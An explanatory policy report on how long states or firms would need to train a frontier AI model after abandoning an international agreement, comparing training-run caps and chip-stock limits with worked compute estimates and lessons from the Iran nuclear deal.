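# Breakout time under chip-stock limits and training-run caps

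## What breakout time measures

Breakout time is the time from a party's decision to abandon an agreement until it has the weapon or technology that the agreement prohibits. In AI governance, the party is a state or firm that agreed not to build a frontier model, meaning an AI system at least as capable as the best of the day. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where negotiators used it to express the strength of a set of limits in months. A longer breakout time gave other governments a better chance of noticing a violation and stopping it before it succeeded.

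No international agreement that limits frontier AI in this way is in force, but researchers have drafted several. One of the fullest drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. It proposes a halt led by the United States and China. The draft restricts computation because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count far more easily than ideas.

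### Training runs, chips and the two limits

A current AI model consists of weights, which are stored numbers that together determine how the model behaves. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. A training run sets these numbers by passing very large amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights a little at each step. The result is a file that its owner can copy and train further.

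Analysts measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one multiplication or addition. According to Scher and colleagues, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

AI chips do this arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, describes in *AI Chip Users* how developers use them for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers). The same chip can do all three jobs. Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The method leaves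 out differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck.

An agreement can limit computation through a training-run cap or a chip-stock limit. Under a training-run cap, no single training run may use more than a stated amount of computation. A party may still own as many chips as it can buy, provided it uses them for inference, research or training runs within the cap. A chip-stock limit restricts the quantity of AI chips a party may hold, whatever it uses them for.

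Scher and colleagues would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the training compute of the two models just mentioned. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Their draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of H100s at 2025 prices, outside monitored facilities. This second rule controls where chips are kept so that inspectors can monitor their use. Unlike a chip-stock limit, it doesn't by itself restrict how many chips a country holds.

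A training-run cap and a chip-stock limit may hold AI at the same level while every party complies, but they differ once a party leaves. A party that abandons a cap can immediately use every chip it had assigned to permitted work for the prohibited run, whereas a party that abandons a stock limit must first acquire more chips or make do with the few it has.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how large this effect could become. It examines Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree to pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while the world goes on building chips. Forethought, a research organisation, reads the scenario as implying about a hundredfold growth in computing capacity by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in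 computing makes an intelligence explosion, a runaway in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year at the start of the pause would last about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and a day or less if it collapsed in 2040. The fivefold figure is a judgement that nobody has measured, so the two weeks and the single day deserve little trust as forecasts. It is much more certain that chips accumulating under a software pause shorten the time to breakout. Forethought's alternative is to stop adding chips and let software advance slowly. It leans towards starting that way but is unsure which course is safer overall, because more chips may allow models whose reasoning people can read, and software advances leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

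### The Iran deal

Breakout time entered diplomacy through the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The study *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* treats the measure as a creation of the negotiations. That seems right, since negotiators chose a quantity they could calculate and bargain over in public. A State Department official later called it "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), which also describes it as an unclassified proxy for Iran's capabilities.

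Natural uranium contains little of the isotope uranium-235, and centrifuges raise its share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, while a weapon takes about 90 percent. In the Iranian case, breakout time meant the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, sets that amount at about 27 kilograms, as a former agency official explains in The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*.

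Before the deal, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The framework agreed in April 2015 would extend it to at least one year for at least ten years, according to the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The Washington Institute reported the American view that a full year would leave enough time to detect a violation and take diplomatic or military action.

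The twelve-month figure depends on the permitted machines and the permitted material in combination, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* Iran agreed to go from about 19,000 installed centrifuges to 6,104, with only 5,060 of them enriching uranium, all of its slow first-generation type. It also agreed to cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300 and to enrich no further than 3.67 percent. A country with few centrifuges can still break out quickly if it starts from a large stock of partly enriched uranium. Iran was in a similar position before the interim accord of 2013, when it held about 200 kilograms of gas enriched to 20 percent, nearly enough for a bomb after further enrichment. This stock had a large effect on the estimate at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's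 *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

These limits have rough counterparts in AI. A ceiling on centrifuges corresponds to a chip-stock limit. A ceiling on enrichment level resembles a training-run cap, since both restrict how far the machines may go in permitted use. The uranium stock resembles the models a party has already trained, which it could train further.

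Breakout time then shortened as the deal broke down. The United States announced its withdrawal in May 2018, and from July 2019 the IAEA recorded Iranian activities beyond the agreed limits. *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020), by JINSA, an advocacy group critical of the deal, put breakout time at roughly four months by September 2020. The Congressional Research Service reports that a State Department official gave an estimate of as little as one week in March 2022, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency judged it "probably less than one week" in May 2025.

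Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence what its breakout time is. American and Israeli strikes hit the nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and further strikes began in February 2026. The agency believes that Iran still has 440.9 kilograms of uranium gas enriched up to 60 percent. Iran's foreign minister has said that the enriched uranium is under rubble and that there is no plan to recover it.

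Two details of this history carry over to AI. First, limits on equipment don't remove experience already gained. State Department officials said that returning to the original limits would no longer restore the original one-year breakout time, because Iran had since learned to run better centrifuges. Second, breakout time measures what a party could do, so an analyst needs other evidence to judge what it intends. In 2025, American intelligence still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although its breakout time was under a week.

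### Where the comparison with AI fails

Iran had 19,000 centrifuges and could put two thirds of them into monitored storage without much harm to anyone's economy. AI chips already exist in far greater numbers and earn money every day. The world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep a country from assembling enough capacity for its first bomb, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would already have enough chips for frontier training, having used them to train today's frontier models. A training-run cap would leave these stocks in place, but a meaningful chip-stock limit would require states to give up or lock away equipment in which their firms have invested enormous sums, and Forethought expects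 great reluctance to do so.

AI can also speed up its own development, unlike enriched uranium. Having half the enriched uranium needed for a bomb shortens the remaining work but does not make the centrifuges spin faster, whereas a capable model can write code and run experiments for the team training the next one. Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies already claim that AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two AI powers, assumes this effect. In its scenario, research on the same computing runs ten times as fast once AI surpasses human scientists in every field as it did when AI could first automate machine-learning engineering. If the real speedup is anything like that, a pause set close to the prohibited level leaves a much shorter breakout time than its position on a capability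 scale would suggest.

Another difficulty, which the nuclear analogy tends to hide, is that nobody can name the amount of training that yields a dangerous model, whereas the IAEA could name 27 kilograms. Scher and colleagues concede this when they explain why they set their cap so low. Anyone estimating an AI breakout time therefore has to choose the endpoint, and that choice may change the estimate more than any measurement of chips does. The analogy has still attracted people, and a September 2026 proposal would set the terms of an AI pause by its breakout time.

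### Start, finish and party

Two careful analysts can report breakout times that differ by a factor of fifty for the same agreement and the same chips. Usually neither has made a mistake, and the estimates differ because the analysts measured from different starting events, measured to different end events, or considered different parties.

In the strict sense, breakout time starts when a party decides to abandon the agreement, so it includes the time spent reassigning machines from customers to training, assembling data, and debugging. Some of that work causes a fixed delay that more chips do not shorten. But other governments cannot see the decision, which makes it a difficult starting point to use. They can see a formal notice of withdrawal, if the party gives one, and they may or may not see the first prohibited operation.

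Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training computation and recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. He supposes that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires the chips for a run at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took around four months, and he argues that members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. A short notice period makes this possible, but it also gives less warning to the members who remain in the agreement. Finke notes that four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods among 86 international agreements, so most of them require longer notice.

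The finishing line can be defined in at least as many ways. For a party that has fallen behind, the natural one is parity, reached when it matches the frontier at which everyone else has frozen. Another is a stated dangerous capability, such as the ability to automate AI research. A third is a lead large enough to be decisive, which authors define in different ways. To calculate breakout time, an analyst has to translate the chosen line into a target run, which is the training run whose completion counts as breakout, and give its size in FLOP.

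In Gan's model, breakout time depends heavily on how breakout is defined, even when nothing about the countries changes. Suppose two countries have equal capability and equal computing, and one of them secretly resumes development at the start of a pause. If breakout means passing the other's frozen frontier, it takes no time, because the first step forward puts the violator ahead. If it means making as much progress as full-speed development would make in its first six months, it takes six months. Under the paper's most demanding definition, it takes eighteen.

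The Iranian figures contain the same ambiguity. As the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* notes, they always measured the time to produce enough uranium for one bomb, not the time to build the bomb. In 2015 the White House gave a separate timeline of at least a year for a warhead. The distinction hardly mattered at first, because Iran would have needed about a year for the uranium and about a year for the other steps, and could have done both at once. By the spring of 2022 it mattered a great deal. American officials then estimated one week for the uranium and still about a year for the rest, so newspapers could report either number as "breakout" time.

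The last choice is which party to measure, and people often make it without noticing. An agreement may bind states, but firms train the models. If a government can order its firms to pool their chips, the relevant stock is the country's. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Out of a world total of 15 million H100-equivalents, that is more than 10 million, far more than any one AI developer would have for its own training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. They rent them, so ownership is a poor guide to what a single firm could do. A chip-stock limit therefore has to specify whether a party "holds" the chips it owns or the chips it can use. A limit that counts only ownership would miss several of the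 firms it was meant to cover.

A trailing state has fewer chips than the leader and further to go. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if China paused as well, the next actor would probably need a couple of years. These estimates assume a rival that never stopped, so they are only a rough guide to breakout times, but they show how widely the times can vary. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader takes 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it has little research capacity of its own, and 4.4 months if it has as much computing as the leader.

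A small calculation, in which every input is an assumption, illustrates the effect of the party. The target run is 10²⁷ FLOP. Each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which corresponds to a peak of about 10¹⁵ in 16-bit arithmetic and a utilisation (the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves) of 40 percent. The calculation leaves out the fixed delay and assumes that all the chips can work on one run. Each chip then contributes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the target run needs about 29 million chip-days.

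| Party (illustrative) | H100-equivalents | Time for the target run |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state, pooling part of its firms' chips | 1,000,000 | 29 days |
| One firm | 100,000 | 9.5 months |
| Trailing state | 20,000 | 4 years |

Every row uses the same rule, target and chip speed. The breakout time is four weeks for the leading state and four years for the trailing state, so the figure an analyst reports depends on which state they worry about. A million chips is a reasonable figure for the first row, since it is less than a tenth of what the five American companies owned at the end of 2025.

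In the same example, breakout time depends on when the count starts. Suppose the leading state gives four months' notice, respects the cap until the notice expires, and then begins training. The other parties have about five months from the notice, but 29 days from the first prohibited operation. If the state instead begins training the day it gives notice, it finishes three months before the notice period ends.

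### Open withdrawal and secret violation

A party can leave an agreement openly or violate it secretly, and each case needs its own estimate of breakout time. In an open withdrawal, the party can use all its declared chips for the target run, at full speed and in known data centres. The other parties learn of the withdrawal almost immediately but have little time to respond. A secret violation is far slower, but the other parties may not know it has begun. The party has to rely on hidden chips that the others have not counted, or divert declared chips in amounts small enough to escape the inspectors. In the illustration above, a leading state with a million declared chips and 20,000 hidden ones could break out openly in about four weeks, while its hidden chips alone would take four years, the same as the trailing state's.

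The Iran estimates covered only one of these. The one-year figure, the best-known breakout time in arms control, assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities. The Congressional Research Service, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, considered this the less likely course because the IAEA would almost certainly detect production at known sites. It expected Iran to use covert facilities if it went for a bomb. The figure was still of some use, because by making the declared route slow and visible, the deal pushed any attempt towards the covert one, where Iran would have had to build a second enrichment programme undetected. But the figure did not measure Iran's full potential, and one based on declared chips would not measure an AI power's full potential either.

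People disagree about whether open withdrawal or covert projects are the greater worry for AI, and their views so far rest more on judgement than evidence. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defence of that scenario by people who worked on it, rates the risk that the deal breaks down as larger and more neglected than the risk of covert projects. Gan's model is about covert projects, in which one side advances in secret while its rival stays paused. A training-run cap with large declared chip stocks is weakest against open withdrawal, because the withdrawing party already has the chips. A chip-stock limit greatly slows breakout after open withdrawal, but it also makes each hidden chip matter more, since hidden chips are then a larger share of the party's total.

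The line between open and secret breakout is not always clear. Many treaties let a member withdraw if it declares that extraordinary events have made this necessary, but others may reject the claim. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. Iran is an even less clear case. It exceeded the limits step by step, with inspectors recording much of it, and its breakout time shrank from a year to about a week without any single event that everyone would have called a breakout.

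## Calculating breakout time under a cap on training runs

A party that leaves a training-run cap already has its chips. Its breakout time is therefore the fixed delay plus the time those chips need to compute the target run:

Breakout time = fixed delay + target run ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

The target run is measured in FLOP, and the bracket gives the FLOP that the whole fleet performs each second, so dividing the run by the bracket gives a time in seconds. Utilisation is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

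Peak speed and utilisation have to refer to the same kind of arithmetic, because chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and its 16-bit peak is half that. The useful speed in the earlier illustration, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, is therefore 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic but 20 percent in 8-bit. An analyst who multiplies the 8-bit peak by the 16-bit utilisation will underestimate the computing time by half.

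### Checking the speed against real runs

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough detail about its model DeepSeek-V3 in a December 2024 technical report to test this figure. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. The model processed 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and used 37 billion of its weights on each one.

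Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to run the model forwards and four to work out how each weight should change. The run therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the run lasted about 54 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, the formula would have predicted 46 days, which is 14 percent too short.

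Meta reported a slightly higher speed for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip on 16,384 H100s. The assumption is therefore reasonable for chips of that generation, if a little generous, but it could be too low for newer methods. When Scher and colleagues estimate the cost of training runs on newer chips, they assume 50 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, an H100-equivalent would perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which would cut every computing time below by 60 percent.

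These checks have two gaps. Neither run used more than 16,384 chips, so any speed for a million chips is an extrapolation. DeepSeek's chip-hours also leave out the earlier research and trial runs, so they test only the computing part of the formula, not the fixed delay.

### A worked example

Suppose the target run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per H100-equivalent, the run needs about 14.5 million chip-days. That is 145 days on 100,000 chips or 14.5 days on a million.

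Grok 4 is more than a year old, and a party that abandons an agreement would probably want a model beyond last year's frontier, so the table repeats the calculation for a target ten times larger. All its figures are illustrative and assume that speed per chip is the same at every scale, that the whole fleet can work on one run, and that there is no fixed delay.

| H100-equivalents in the run | Target of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Target of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
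|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 4 years |
| 300,000 | 48 days | 16 months |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 days | 145 days |
| 3,000,000 | 5 days | 48 days |
| 10,000,000 | 1.4 days | 14.5 days |

Computing time is proportional to the target and inversely proportional to the chip stock, so an error in either changes the answer by the same factor. High estimates of a large developer's chip stock are typically two or three times the low ones, whereas two informed people could easily disagree about the target by a factor of ten.

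### The fixed delay

Engineers have to reassign machines, connect the chips as one system, adapt the software to run on more chips, assemble data and debug. After the target run ends, they still have to do post-training and testing.

Moving data is one small obstacle. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that writes about AI risk, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Sending the training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives. A state using its own data centres would usually have the data nearby, but one that pulled together chips from many owners might have to move it.

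Post-training can be slow for a different reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks over many rounds, and its developers adjust the weights after each round according to the results. More chips allow more attempts per round, but they don't shorten the tasks. With hypothetical figures of two hours per round and 500 rounds in sequence, the process takes about 42 days on any number of chips.

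Nobody has published a measured fixed delay for a breakout, so an analyst has to assume one. If the delay is 60 days, again as an illustration, a party with a million chips needs about 75 days to reach the 5 × 10²⁶ target. A second million chips would save only a week. For the target ten times larger, the second million cuts the total from 205 days to 132.

It helps to know the stock at which computing time equals the fixed delay, because past that point no quantity of extra chips can cut breakout time by more than half:

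Crossover stock = target run ÷ (fixed delay × useful speed per chip)

With a 60-day delay, the crossover is about 240,000 H100-equivalents for the smaller target and 2.4 million for the larger. For a party well above the crossover, engineers, data and software determine most of the breakout time, so its rivals should worry mainly about those preparations.

The agreement may allow some of that preparation. A party that has secretly decided to leave can collect data, write software and test it in small permitted runs while it still appears to comply. Other governments would then see only the much shorter interval between withdrawal and the finished model.

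### Why the size of the cap is not in the formula

The formula includes the target, the number of chips and their speed, but not the cap. A party with a million chips needs 14.5 days of computing to reach the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP target whether the agreement capped runs at 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The cap applies only while a party remains a member, and three years of running models for customers doesn't slow the chips, though some will have worn out.

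A low cap still helps indirectly, partly because it leaves large-scale methods untested. Going from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a 500-fold jump. Developers normally scale up in smaller steps, because training can become unstable at a new size and settings that work on a small model can fail on a large one. A team that had run nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP for years would probably spend longer on debugging and might have to restart. In the formula, this lengthens the fixed delay or adds the compute used in wasted runs to the target.

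How much the cap helps depends on the size of the target run. The leading firms have already completed runs around the size of Grok 4's, and under an agreement they would lose that ability only gradually, as staff moved on and software went out of date. The cap may help more for a target of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, because fewer teams, if any, would have completed a run that large.

A low cap also makes more of the run an obvious violation. A run looks lawful until its total passes the cap, so the computing time left after that point is:

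Time from crossing the cap to completion = (target run − cap) ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

In the worked example, a million chips exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after 42 minutes and need more than 14 further days to complete the breakout. Under a cap of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they could train for a week before breaking any rule, and would then need only another week. Total breakout time is the same in both cases, but the lower cap gives inspectors more time when the evidence of a violation is unambiguous, provided they can see what the chips are doing.

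The cap may also affect how large a cluster firms build. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about a month on 1,000 H100-equivalents, so a firm that respected such a cap would have little reason to link 100,000 chips for training, though it might still link them to serve large models. A low cap also leaves a withdrawing party with weaker models to build on, which matters if it can continue training from saved weights.

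### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The main detailed proposal for a training-run cap, a 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would have to register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, the draft's limit outside monitored facilities.

Registration would be a large undertaking, because the authors want to find existing chips as well as track new ones. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would trace them through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. The authors reject voluntary registration because China would assume the United States was hiding chips, and the United States would assume the same of China. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the machines. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the inspectors' work, with fewer visits.

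The same arithmetic helps explain why unregistered clusters are limited to 16 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, five years to reach the cap, and about 2,500 years to reach the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP target. A single unregistered cluster of that size is therefore too slow for frontier training.

Owners could still use registered chips for most purposes, including running existing models for customers without a limit on volume, training medium-sized models by approved methods, and building specialised systems such as those for self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that the medium-sized training runs used no new methods, since a new method would be evidence of prohibited research. This permissive design is meant to keep the benefits of existing AI and is presented as a compromise.

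The drawback of the compromise is that a country that withdraws could use those chips for training runs above the cap. A million registered H100-equivalents, which might serve users full-time under the agreement, could complete the largest permitted run in 42 minutes and one 500 times larger in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout time under their agreement might be too short. They write that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if states instead dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them.

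The paper expresses optimism that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. That optimism has to rest mostly on enforcement because, as the paper notes, measures for detecting secret violations don't prevent open ones. With perfect monitoring, other governments would learn on the first day that a million chips had been switched to a prohibited training run, and they would then have the fixed delay plus two weeks to respond. The draft agreement provides for diplomacy, sanctions and, if those fail, other means of disrupting the project, but sanctions rarely work in two weeks.

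### Who holds the chips now

The world's chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of these were in operation, and if it takes two, about 12 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of estimates updated in November 2026, puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times a year. At that rate, the 12 to 16 million operating at the end of 2025 would become roughly 31 to 42 million by the end of 2026.

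Most of these chips are in the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went there and about 10 percent went to China. If the same U.S. share applies to the chips operating at the end of 2025, the United States had between 9 and 12 million H100-equivalents on its territory.

Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The developers that train frontier models have less available. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five of them in December 2025, from 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI down to 615,000 for SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Together they used about 6.1 million. The estimates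 have wide ranges, particularly for Google DeepMind, whose figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million.

Estimates of China's stock depend on which chips are counted. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 by then, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up the supply from every channel and reached about 2.8 million in April 2026. A companion ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much compute each use of AI in China would require and reached the same figure. The agreement gives some support to the figure, though the two estimates are not fully independent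 because they come from the same newsletter.

The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry counted 1,882 exaflops of AI computing, or 1.9 × 10²¹ operations per second. The figure doesn't specify a number format. It equals 1.9 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or 950,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

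These uncertainties lead to very different estimates of relative computing power. Epoch AI's shares imply that the United States has about seven times as much as China, while 80,000 Hours estimates roughly 16 times as much. Breakout time depends more on a party's absolute number of chips than on this ratio, because a party with 2 million chips can finish a 5 × 10²⁶ run in about a week regardless of how many its rival has.

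The next table shows how long these holdings would take to reach each of the two targets. The times are illustrative and assume 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per H100-equivalent, every chip on one run, and no fixed delay, so they are lower bounds.

| Party | H100-equivalents | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all chips on its territory | about 10 million | 1.4 days | 14 days |
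| Google, chips owned | 5 million | 3 days | 29 days |
| China, all sources, April 2026 | 2.8 million | 5 days | 52 days |
| OpenAI, chips used | 1.74 million | 8 days | 83 days |
| Google DeepMind, chips used | 1.58 million | 9 days | 91 days |
| Anthropic, chips used | 1.19 million | 12 days | 4 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, chips used | 1.00 million | 15 days | 5 months |
| SpaceXAI, chips used | 0.62 million | 24 days | 8 months |

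The rows overlap, so adding them would count some chips more than once. Anthropic, for example, rents mainly from Google and Amazon, so some of its chips are also in Google's row and nearly all are probably in the national row.

China might lose some of its computing if it left an agreement, because Chinese firms rent chips abroad that host governments could switch off the same day. ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026, using numbers it describes as illustrative, that these firms were renting the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, mostly in Malaysia, and that this was a third of all the computing they could use to train advanced models. The United States has already moved to restrict this access, with a rule that month requiring a licence for chips that give Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s in a foreign data centre. Losing all the rented chips would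 leave the equivalent of about 2.4 million H100s out of 3.6 million, and would lengthen the computing time for the larger target from 40 days to 60.

### What keeps a whole fleet out of one run

No developer has trained a model on 10 million chips, and probably no one could soon. Memory is the simplest constraint. Training a model with a trillion weights takes about 16 trillion bytes of memory to store the weights, the planned changes to them and the running averages used to adjust those changes. An H100 holds 80 billion bytes, so each copy of the model must be split across about 200 chips that constantly exchange results. A large run trains many copies on different data and combines their changes after every step.

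That combining step sends a lot of data over the network. Within one building, engineers can install very fast links. Between sites, the changes to a trillion weights, at two bytes each, take 16 seconds to cross a link carrying a trillion bits per second. If a training step takes five seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting, unless engineers add links, compress the data or combine the changes less often. Training across separate sites is therefore harder, but it is possible. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.

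Adding copies also has diminishing returns. More copies let a run process more data in each step, but McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) that past a certain amount, extra data barely improves the step. The run therefore needs a minimum number of steps, one after another. If it needs 100,000 steps and the network allows one every five seconds, it takes at least 5.8 days. Under those assumed figures, having more than about 2.5 million chips would not help a party reach the smaller target any sooner.

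Hardware failures also become a serious problem. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or one for every 2,100 chip-days. It still kept the run productive more than 90 percent of the time. At the same failure rate, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour, and one on a million chips every three minutes. If each interruption stopped the whole fleet for ten minutes, the million-chip run would make no progress. Engineers would have to keep the other chips running while they replaced the faulty ones, and a team that had trained only small models under a cap would have little practice at this.

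Analysts can represent all these limits by multiplying the number of chips by the share that can usefully join the run. That share is uncertain, but ChinaTalk's figures give a rough upper limit for China. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as usable for frontier training. Rented chips provide about a fifth of all China's computing but a third of the computing in these clusters, which implies that the clusters hold at most three fifths of the total. The largest Chinese sites are also small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

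Even if nine in ten of the United States' 10 million chips could not join the run, the remaining million would finish the smaller target in 14.5 days. Networking limits and failures could rule out a breakout that takes a day and a half, but they offer much less protection against one that takes a few weeks.

### Moving chips from serving users to training

Under a strict training-run cap, most chips would serve users, so a withdrawing party would have to convert them to training. The same chips can generally do both jobs, but their owners connect them differently for each. A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight fits on 13 H100s for serving, with a little memory left for users' conversations, and each group of 13 can work alone. Training needs thousands of chips on a shared fast network, which a data centre built for serving may not have.

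Recent purchases may make conversion easier. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The agent measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so the difference suggests new chips are improving in ways that also matter for training. Chips designed only for serving would be an exception, because they would count fully as H100-equivalents but might contribute little to the target run.

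There is no good public evidence on how long it takes to convert a large serving fleet to training, but the conversion time matters only if the chips already available can't finish the run first. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research, which includes training. Suppose OpenAI put the research half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents on the target run at once and added the serving half 30 days later. The research half would finish the smaller target in 17 days, before the serving chips joined. The larger target would take 98 days, compared with 83 if the whole fleet started together and 166 if the serving chips never joined. For the larger target, each day of delay in converting the serving half adds half a day to the run. These figures exclude the other parts of the fixed delay.

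Conversion matters far more where only a small share of the chips is used for training. In its demand-side estimate, ChinaTalk assigns about 128,000 of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents to training. Those chips alone would take 113 days to reach the smaller target, while the full stock would nominally take five. A long-lasting cap would push American firms to use a smaller share of their chips for training too, since chips barred from training large models can still earn money from customers.

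Converting chips means withdrawing services people use. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a new domestic cluster of 100,000 AI processors in Zhengzhou that could meet 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for AI output if it did nothing else. Taking one such cluster away from users would cause shortages or higher prices, and taking ten might shut down most of the country's AI services. A government set on breaking out could accept that for a few weeks but could hardly hide it, so a sudden loss of service would be a useful warning for others.

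### Shorter computing times as stocks grow

A training-run cap doesn't limit chip purchases, so computing time keeps falling even while every party complies. Each time a party's legal stock doubles, the computing part of its breakout time halves. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Under the worked example's assumptions, its whole fleet would have needed 140, 37 and 8 days, respectively, to reach the 5 × 10²⁶ target.

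National stocks grow more slowly than that, but still quickly. The world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The most recent figures are lower. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, which is close to the 2.6-fold annual growth in capacity already mentioned.

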